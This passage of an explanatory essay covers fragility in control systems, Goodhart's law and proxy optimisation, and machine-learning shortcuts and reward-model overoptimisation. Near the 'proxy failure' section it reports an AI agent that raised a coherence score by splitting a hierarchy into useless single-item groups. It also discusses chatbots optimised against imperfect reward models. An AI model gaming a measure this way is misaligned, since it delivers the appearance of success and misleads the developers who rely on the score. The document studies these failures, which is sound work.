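$$m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1$, both gains are $2+\sqrt5\approx4.24$ and the limit is 1.056. The system becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% stronger than the model assumes, or about 8% weaker. Demanding more accuracy makes the system more fragile. With $q=\sigma=100$, it becomes unstable if the actuator is even 0.7% stronger than assumed.

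The trouble arises because the filter uses the model, with $m=1$, to calculate how far each action should have moved the machine. If the actuator pushes harder than $m=1$ implies, the estimate is wrong, which makes the regulator's next action wrong too.

Doyle proved by example that no margin holds for every LQG controller, but his example can't show how many of these controllers have a small margin. The Norwegian control engineer Sigurd Skogestad took up this point in a letter to Doyle. By then, LQG was in use almost everywhere, repackaged as part of a popular method called model predictive control, yet Skogestad saw little mention of poor margins. He asked whether the problem had "disappeared" because engineers choose reasonable weights.

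Skogestad's calculations gave a mixed answer. He first pointed out that the noise in Doyle's example is unusual, because the same disturbance strikes both quantities at once. With that noise, the margin is poor for any choice of weights. Since $d$ and $f$ are always above 4, the actuator can never be more than 6.25% too strong. Skogestad then let the disturbance enter only where the actuator does, which is more typical, and tried several values of $\sigma$ with $q=1$:

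| Controller | Weakest actuator it tolerates | Strongest actuator it tolerates | Longest extra delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's example, $\sigma=1$ | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| Noise at the actuator, $\sigma=1$ | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.13 |
| Noise at the actuator, $\sigma=10^6$ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 0.25 |
| Noise at the actuator, $\sigma=10^{12}$ | 0.47 | 167 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary PID controller | 0.33 | No limit | 0.08 |

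The more typical noise hardly helped by itself. He got good margins only when he also designed the filter for an enormous disturbance. The last row shows a simple controller common in industry, which responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change. Skogestad had tuned it with his own standard method, and was surprised at how well it did.

Doyle's example is unusual, but an optimal controller for fairly ordinary noise can have nearly as small a margin. Skogestad found the example useful when reviewers asked why he didn't use model predictive control, which has mathematical proofs of stability. Most of those proofs assume perfect measurements, and Doyle's example shows what may happen without them.

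### Bode's integral

Choosing different weights can fix a particular controller, but no choice of weights removes a limit that applies to every feedback controller of a certain broad type. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, derived this limit in the 1940s. His theorem underlies the finding that damping a lake's quick fluctuations can amplify its slow ones.

A disturbance to a machine can be broken down into fast and slow oscillations. At each frequency $\omega$, feedback multiplies the effect of the disturbance by a factor $|S(\omega)|$, which engineers call the *sensitivity*. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that the controller halves the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles it. For a machine that is stable without a controller, Bode's integral states that

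$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0 .$$

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback damps a disturbance and positive where feedback amplifies it. The two areas must cancel, so a controller that damps disturbances in one band of frequencies must amplify them in another.

Suppose a controller halves all disturbances slower than 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 cycles per second. The damped area is $10\times\ln 2=6.9$. The controller can spread the matching amplification over faster disturbances, but only up to the frequency at which its hardware stops responding properly. If that is 40 radians per second, the amplification covers a band 30 wide and the sensitivity there is $e^{6.9/30}=1.26$. Other cases follow in the same way:

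| Slow disturbances reduced to | Amplification, if spread over 10–40 rad/s | Amplification, if spread over 10–20 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| One tenth | 2.15 times | 10 times |

High sensitivity at a frequency is dangerous even if few disturbances arrive there, because the largest value of $|S|$, the *peak sensitivity*, also shows how close the system is to instability. A system with a peak of 2 is guaranteed to stay stable if its actuator is up to twice as strong as expected, but with a peak of 10 the guarantee covers an increase of only 11%.

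The theorem applies to linear feedback loops whose properties don't change over time and whose response dies away fast enough at high frequencies. With unlimited hardware, an engineer could spread the amplification over such a wide range of frequencies that it hardly mattered. Digital controllers, which act at regular intervals, have only a finite range to spread it over. In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) prove the equivalent theorem for digital controllers and call the trade-off the "waterbed effect". Their result also implies that the geometric mean of the sensitivity over all frequencies is exactly 1, however the controller is designed.

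### The extra cost of an unstable aircraft

If a machine is unstable without its controller, the two areas no longer cancel. Bode's integral then equals $\pi$ times the sum of the rates at which the machine's unstable motions grow, so amplification must exceed damping, and the excess grows with the machine's instability. In one of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples, a magnet that holds an object in the air, the geometric mean of the sensitivity is 1.22.

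Aircraft designers sometimes accept this drawback for the sake of efficiency. The experimental X-29, which flew 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, had forward-swept wings with small control surfaces ahead of them, so it needed no horizontal tail. This saved the tail's weight and avoided the downward force that a tail usually has to supply. But without the aircraft's controller, any deviation of the nose from level flight would have grown at a rate of about 6 per second, doubling roughly every eighth of a second.

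The control engineer Gunter Stein later used Bode's integral to show why the design teams had struggled. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA study, reviews his calculation. Stein assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises steadily up to a frequency $\Omega_1$, below which the controller has to perform well, stays at its peak $M$ up to the hardware's limit $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond that. With a growth rate $p$, Bode's integral then gives

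$$M=\exp\left(\frac{\pi p+\Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

For the X-29, $p=6$, $\Omega_1=3$ and $\Omega_a=40$, so the peak is 1.73. A stable aircraft with the same hardware would have had a peak of 1.08. Military rules required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees. The phase margin measures how much the controller's response may lag before the aircraft becomes unstable. A peak of 1.31 or less guarantees the required margin, while a peak of 1.73 guarantees only 34 degrees.

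The X-29 teams had argued for years about what each was doing wrong. Stein said a quick calculation at the start would have shown them that "this thing is going to be marginal". The aircraft eventually flew with an exemption from the usual margins.

Grauer checked Stein's account against detailed models of the aircraft. The theorem held to every decimal place shown, and the least stable condition had a phase margin of 35 degrees. Stein had attributed the limit of 40 to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the flight computer, but Grauer traced it mainly to the actuators and the way the controller compensated for them. The limit therefore depended partly on the design of the controller.

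He then applied the method to the X-59, an aircraft built to make a quieter sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its frame starts to vibrate at about half the frequency, so controlling it is not much easier. The simple formula was too imprecise to predict its margins. Direct tests on the models showed that the aircraft was safe enough, although its engineers had also had to accept margins below the military standard. Bode's theorem is exact, but the accuracy of an estimate based on it depends on the assumed shape and hardware limit.

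### What robust control buys, and its price

Doyle ended his 1978 note by advising designers to test the margins of each LQG controller they build, since theory guarantees none. Such a test takes little effort and would have exposed the weakness in his own example at once.

*Robust control* makes such errors part of the design problem. The engineer states how far the real machine may differ from the model, for example that an actuator may have between half and twice its expected strength. The engineer then looks for a controller that keeps the machine stable, and if possible performing well, anywhere in that range.

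One early method, which Doyle suggested in his note and Skogestad tried, is to design the filter for a much larger disturbance than anyone expects. The filter then relies more on the sensor and less on the model, so errors in the model do less harm, but it passes on more of the sensor's noise. If the disturbance and the sensor noise in Skogestad's second row both actually have intensity 1, the optimal filter's estimate of $x_2$ has a typical error of 3.2. The filter designed for $\sigma=10^6$ tolerates a sixfold increase in actuator strength, but its typical error is about 111. An engineer could choose a value in between, or buy a quieter sensor.

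Bode's integral also means that a larger margin leaves a controller less able to reduce slow disturbances. A stable machine might again need to damp disturbances below 10 radians per second, with room for amplification from 10 to 40. Its controller can reduce slow disturbances to an eighth of their size if the specification lets the sensitivity reach 2, but only to 45% if the specification caps it at 1.31 to guarantee a phase margin of 45 degrees. The safer machine therefore holds less steady in everyday operation, and its owner would need faster hardware to get both the larger margin and the stronger damping.

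The engineer's choice of which errors to include also matters. Grauer points out that a controller can pass separate tests for errors in strength and in timing and still fail when both occur together, so he prefers to look at the peak sensitivity. The PID controller in Skogestad's table tolerates any increase in actuator strength, but an extra delay of 0.08 seconds makes it unstable, whereas Doyle's notoriously fragile controller can withstand 0.13 seconds.

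Alderson and Doyle think this happens on a larger scale in advanced technology. Engineers add sensors, backups and automatic controls to make a system robust, and these additions come to account for most of its complexity. The additions can also fail, or an attacker can take control of them, so engineers add more protection. Alderson and Doyle call this a "complexity spiral". They support it with examples, so unlike Bode's integral, it is not a law that every design must obey. A thicker column, for instance, tolerates a larger tilt without adding parts that could fail.

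## When the measure is not the goal

Doyle's controllers failed because the machine differed from the model, but a control engineer can at least write down the quantity to minimise. A school that wants educated children, or a central bank that wants stable prices, usually has to rely on a proxy. Optimising hard for a proxy can do harm even if conditions never change.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

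In the early 1970s several central banks tried to steer their economies by targeting the growth of the money supply. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line. The oil shock and rising inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old statistical relationships anyway, but those that officials had chosen as targets seemed to break down the most. One reason was that banks could easily invent new kinds of account that the official money supply figures did not include.

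In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Exam results can be a good guide to a school that teaches normally, but drilling pupils for the exam makes the results less reliable and takes time away from other lessons.

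The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. It is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but omits his "tend to", even though some measures remain good when they become targets.

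### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the measure is only partly correlated with the goal, so the options with the highest scores owe some of their score to error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The team will be less exceptional at basketball than it is in height.
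- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: something else makes both the measure and the goal high, so raising the measure directly does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which mainly reports experiments on scoring AI answers, suggests the length of an answer as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding a poor answer doesn't improve it.
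- *Adversarial*: people who know about the measure manipulate it. Once players hear that the coach is selecting on height, some will put lifts in their shoes.

A coach can allow for the regressional effect by checking how well tall players did in the past and expecting less of the next ones. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four to beat. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the data come from the ordinary range and the change may be abrupt. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) divides them into cases where a factor that the model left out comes to dominate and cases where optimisation pushes the system into a different regime, as when a clear lake turns cloudy.

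### Selecting on a score with ordinary error

In the simplest mathematical case, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an independent error $\xi$, and both $G$ and $\xi$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of the goal, given a score of $m$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}\,m=\frac{m}{2}.$$

An option that scores 4 is therefore worth 2 on average. That is only half its score, but the average option is worth 0, and the chance that this one is worse than average is only about 0.2%.

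The correlation between measure and goal is 0.71 across all options but only 0.27 among those that score above 4. By Strathern's wording, $M$ has ceased to be a good measure. Yet the options keep getting better, without limit, as the required score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a *benign* Goodhart's law. They prove that it also holds when goal and error are correlated, as long as both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error.

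### When the error has a heavy tail

If two independent values from the same bell curve add up to 4, they are most likely to be close to 2 each, because values quickly become rarer further from the average. With a *heavy-tailed* error, the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from a good option with some luck.

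Suppose half the applicants for a job are suitable ($G=1$) and half are not ($G=0$). An interviewer's score is $G$ plus an error of at least 0.5, which exceeds any larger $x$ with probability $1/(4x^2)$. An employer who raises the pass mark gets these results:

| Pass mark | Applicants who pass | Share of them who are suitable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 90% |
| 2 | 16% | 80% |
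| 4 | 2.2% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 55% |

At a pass mark of 1.5, every suitable applicant passes, but only one in nine unsuitable applicants does. At a pass mark of 10, a suitable applicant needs an error of at least 9 and an unsuitable one needs an error of at least 10. These errors are almost equally rare (1 in 324 and 1 in 400), so passing is weak evidence that an applicant is suitable. If the error had followed a bell curve with variance 1, 98% of the applicants who passed a mark of 4 would have been suitable.

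*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about selecting for high scores on a measure that equals the goal plus some error. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as selection gets harder, the goal's expected value approaches what it would be without selection. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit.

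A high correlation between the measure and the goal is little protection against this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal with a limited range and a measure whose error follows a power law. They estimate that selection can become counterproductive when it keeps less than a share of about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is about 14%.

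"Catastrophic" is a strong word, though, for the case where the error is independent of the goal. In that case, a better option is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the options that pass are at least as good on average as the whole pool. The employer loses only the effort of selecting and the gains a lower pass mark would have brought.

Selection can do worse than picking at random only if the error depends on the goal. Suppose the errors of suitable applicants never exceed 1, while a few unsuitable applicants forge brilliant references. Then only unsuitable applicants score above 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in a case like this, where the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, the expected goal can fall without limit. This can happen even if the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal.

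Tail thickness alone doesn't determine the outcome either. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, and hard selection drives the goal to its minimum. A *lighter* tail makes the goal fall faster in this example.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true satisfaction was 56,539, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of only 986. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real platforms.

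*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these theorems to general-purpose AI. It argues that any proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and that the error can grow along any of them, so the error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. It concludes that a *strong* Goodhart regime, where further optimisation does harm, is a plausible default. Since nobody can tell in advance where that harm begins, the paper calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

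But this argument for heavy tails includes no measurements of them. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, although they think the errors probably depend on the goal. Uncertainty about the breaking point is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the point is close.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Treating the error as random explains little about where it comes from. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a proxy that omits part of the goal. In their model the world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An optimiser maximises a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one.

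If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of these attributes further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The main theorem also assumes that, for any level of value $u$, the states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Then, however low $u$ is, optimising the proxy eventually lowers value to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The assumption is also necessary, because without it, optimising some incomplete proxy would not have this effect.

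Suppose a town divides a budget of 30 between schools ($a$), roads ($b$) and parks ($c$), each of which must get at least 0.1, and its residents value the result at $\ln a+\ln b+\ln c$. The best split is 10 each, which is worth 6.9. If the council optimises a proxy that leaves out parks and weights schools and roads equally, schools and roads get 14.95 each, parks get 0.1, and the value to residents falls to 3.1.

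The loss depends heavily on how low the omitted item can go:

| Lowest possible spending on parks | Schools and roads get | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 each | 6.7 |
| 1 | 14.5 each | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 each | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 15.0 each | −1.5 |

A law that guaranteed parks a sixth of the budget would prevent almost all the damage, even if the council never learned to value them. (The theorem strictly requires a value function defined for every number, and logarithms exist only for positive ones, so the town illustrates the theorem without quite meeting its conditions.)

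The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If residents valued the plain sum $a+b+c$, every way of spending the whole budget would be worth 30, and leaving parks out of the proxy would do no harm.

### How far the assumptions hold

The town's budget is fixed, but optimising a proxy can also create resources. Better schools and roads might make the town richer. With parks still at 0.1, residents would be as well off as under the even split once the budget reached about 200, nearly seven times the original. Making up for complete neglect of the parks would take that much growth, but far less would make up for slight neglect. Some omitted things also rise with the measure instead of competing with it, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

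The theorem also assumes that optimisation never stops. If the town starts with 5 each for schools and roads and 20 for parks, the value is 6.2. Following the proxy raises it to 6.9 before it starts to fall. Most of the damage comes at the end. Cutting parks from 10 to 5 lowers the value by 0.2, while cutting them from 5 to 0.1 lowers it by 3.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in their own example, a website that ranks content for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these into the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the true value eventually falls below its starting point.

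Finally, the proxy never changes. When parks get 0.1, an extra pound spent there does about 150 times as much good as one spent on schools, and a council that talked to residents would probably find out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can help. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the optimiser wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements, but people have to revise it before the optimiser moves too far. Alternatively, the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in value.

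Wheat breeders updated their targets similarly when they replaced varieties that had lost their disease resistance. But both remedies require someone to observe or control what the proxy leaves out, and people often leave things out because they are hard to measure.

### Proxies that are almost right

A proxy can include everything people care about and still give those things the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, partly in response to Neth's objection that the earlier theorem considers only proxies that leave something out. They ask whether an AI system can pass a strict test of resemblance to human values and still produce a terrible outcome when it optimises for its own values.

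One of their results concerns states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, every such state, including the one people like least, can be reached by optimising some proxy that values every attribute. In their example, an AI agent running a restaurant values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

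In the town, the outcome depends on how wrong the weights are. If the council's proxy gives parks half the weight of schools or roads, parks get 6 and the value is 6.8, almost as good as the best split. If it gives them a hundredth of the weight, parks get 0.15 and the value is 3.5, hardly better than leaving them out.

Another result is that a proxy can pass a test of agreement with human values and still rate the worst state as the best. Such a proxy exists for any test over a continuous range of possible states, however strict, that tolerates some disagreement. The proxy matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state, and a powerful enough optimiser will find the spike. A railway junction with two switches is a small-scale example. The switches can be set in four ways, and a controller that rates three of them as people do may still rate the fourth highest,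 even though it makes two trains crash.

A measure that stays close to the goal for almost every option gives a much weaker guarantee than one that stays close for every option. If a measure is never more than $\delta$ away from the goal, the option with the highest score is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best option, however hard anyone searches. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the options that optimisation finds.

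Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They admit that the proxy with the spike isn't particularly natural, and expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned. They still favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one.

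### Proxy failure and fragility

Cross and colleagues call values "fragile" when a small error in describing them can ruin them, which is different from fragility to a disturbance. When a proxy fails, the score stays high while the goal is poorly met, even if conditions stay the same. A system that is fragile to disturbances can score well and meet its goal until a disturbance makes it fail at both.

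A measure can fail while the system stays resilient. If bus drivers skip stops to arrive on time, punctuality no longer reflects how well the company serves its passengers. But the company still has its spare bus and experienced drivers, and can cope with snow as well as before. Once the manager also counts missed stops, the drivers can go back to making every stop. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a case from software. An AI agent was improving a program that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups. It found that it could raise the coherence score by making more and smaller groups. Many ended up with a single item, which made the hierarchy useless. The developers noticed, limited the number of levels and added another measure. The agent never met all three of their criteria in 15 runs, but a bad run did no lasting damage and the developers could try again.

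A system can be fragile even when the measure matches the goal, as American maize was in 1970. Farmers wanted a lot of grain at low cost, and bushels per acre and cost per bushel measured that well. But the crop was vulnerable to race T of the blight fungus, and a better way of counting grain in 1968 would not have revealed the danger. When the epidemic came, the harvest figures recorded the loss accurately. Roads can be fragile in a similar way. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) points out that transport and production systems are often most efficient close to the point where they break down. A motorway carries the most cars per hour when it is nearly full, but one driver who brakes too hard can then start a jam.

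Both problems occurred in the German spruce forests. Villagers lost grazing, which the timber tables omitted, and it took no drought or storm for this to happen. Much later, the spruce proved vulnerable to drought and bark beetles. Neither counting the grazing nor mixing beech in with the spruce would have solved both problems.

Leaving part of the goal out of a measure can also make a system fragile. Suppose the third item in the town's budget is flood defence instead of parks. The council's proxy omits it, so spending on it falls to 0.1. This leaves the town fragile to floods, but residents notice nothing until the river rises.

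Fragility can always be described as a proxy failure of this kind if the goal is defined broadly enough. Maize farmers wanted good harvests in every year, including blight years, so a record of yields in years without blight arguably missed part of their goal. But the two problems still need different checks. A survey of passengers will reveal that buses are skipping stops, whereas a survey of farmers in 1968 would have found them satisfied with their seed. Only exposing the plants to the new strain would have shown that they were vulnerable to it.

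## Machine learning: what training on a score leaves out

A survey of maize farmers in 1968 would have reached only people who had never encountered race T. Machine-learning developers often rely on a check with a similar limitation. They collect labelled examples, such as photographs of animals, and set some aside at random as a *test set*. An algorithm adjusts a model until it labels the remaining training examples well, and the developers then measure its accuracy on the test set. A model can't do well on the test set just by memorising the training examples. But both sets come from the same source, so a rule that works only for that source will score well on both.

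An old forest already had mixed species and deep soil when foresters began to simplify it, but a neural network starts with no skills. Fragility in a trained network therefore usually comes from something it never learned rather than something it lost.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that works on the test set but fails under other conditions. Its simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes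 moved.

The same thing happens with real data. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise them on a beach. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Animals take shortcuts too. Researchers found that rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colours they could barely see were smelling the paint.

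Some shortcuts raise a model's score, while others don't affect it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model on those pictures had to use it, and further training for accuracy could only strengthen that reliance. In the star example, a rule based on shape would have scored just as well as one based on position, so the developers could have had a sturdier model without losing any test accuracy.

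Waterbirds, a standard test of shortcuts, uses pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that ordinary training gave only 57.3% accuracy on the worst group of pictures. The model had learned one shared rule for the typical pictures but had fitted the exceptions more or less one by one, so a small change to an exception often changed the label the model gave it. Kumar used this to find the exceptions and gave them more weight in training, which raised the worst group's accuracy to 80.8%. With labels that marked the groups, it reached 85.8%. The data therefore contained the information needed for a better rule, but training for average accuracy did little to make the model use it.

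Success on one such test may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared various remedies on several such tests. The better a remedy did on Waterbirds, the worse it tended to do on another test, NICO++.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of the standard image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, which had first been trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

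| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was little help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy could not have reliably picked the copies that did best on corrupted pictures.

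The differences were much smaller for unusual settings, so how far models with equal scores diverge depends on the disturbance. Such differences can also matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from familiar cameras.

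This kind of fragility may be easy to reduce. If the ResNet scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 copies should score about 25%, five points above the average, with practically the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. But to identify that copy, the developer has to think of testing them all on pixelated pictures.

### When a better score carries over

If training for a score generally made models fragile, the models with the highest scores should lose the most accuracy when the data change. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding two famous test sets with new pictures from the same sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. Researchers had been competing on the old test sets for almost ten years, so Goodhart's law would suggest that the newest models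 had become good at classifying little besides those particular pictures.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly

$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%,$$

so an extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet it went with 1.1. Ten years of competition had produced real improvements. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures, since they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest ones.

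The comparison is less favourable to the best CIFAR-10 model when expressed in errors. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of one of the weakest models less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The best model was still far more accurate on both tests, which is what matters to someone choosing between them.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 models and larger changes in the data. The researchers rescaled accuracies so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%, and drew a straight line through the models' scores on familiar and changed data. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. Bigger models, longer training and more data mostly moved a model along the line.

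This is strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it is also compatible with underspecification. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models of nearly identical quality. A two-point difference is easy to miss on a line that runs from 60% to 95%, but it is the only visible difference among copies with the same ordinary score.

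A model's accuracy on familiar data is sometimes a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. Among models that detect breast cancer in tissue samples, those with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% at a new hospital with different staining and imaging. For wildlife camera photographs, a straight-line fit to accuracy in familiar places explained 88% of the variation in accuracy in new places among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those that weren't.

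Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label, and deliberately mislabelled some of the digits. Among models that fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones, those that did better on familiar data did worse when colour was less closely tied to the label. This pattern disappeared when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

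Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that success on past data can't guarantee success in an open world that keeps changing. They are right, and the tissue samples show how much this can matter. But they go on to argue that general machine intelligence is impossible, and the lack of a guarantee is not nearly enough to show that. Miller and colleagues found that performance stayed quite predictable under many changes, even though no existing theory guaranteed it.

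### How far to trust a model of human judgement

Helpful answers do not have correct labels in the way that pictures of cows do, so developers of chatbots ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

Measuring the effects of heavy optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers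 had really improved.

The simplest method is *best-of-n*: the chatbot writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks one. The other is *reinforcement learning*, which changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure optimisation pressure, the researchers used the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score fits

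$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. $\alpha$ describes how fast the true score rises at the start, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

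With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing from ten answers brings most of the benefit, and choosing from even 60,000 leaves the user better off than having only one. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation.

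Bell-curve errors alone would slow the rise in the true score but not reverse it, so the researchers think the true score falls mainly because optimisation finds answers unlike any the reward model learned from. The optimisation itself creates the unfamiliar conditions, without an outside change such as a drought or a new opponent.

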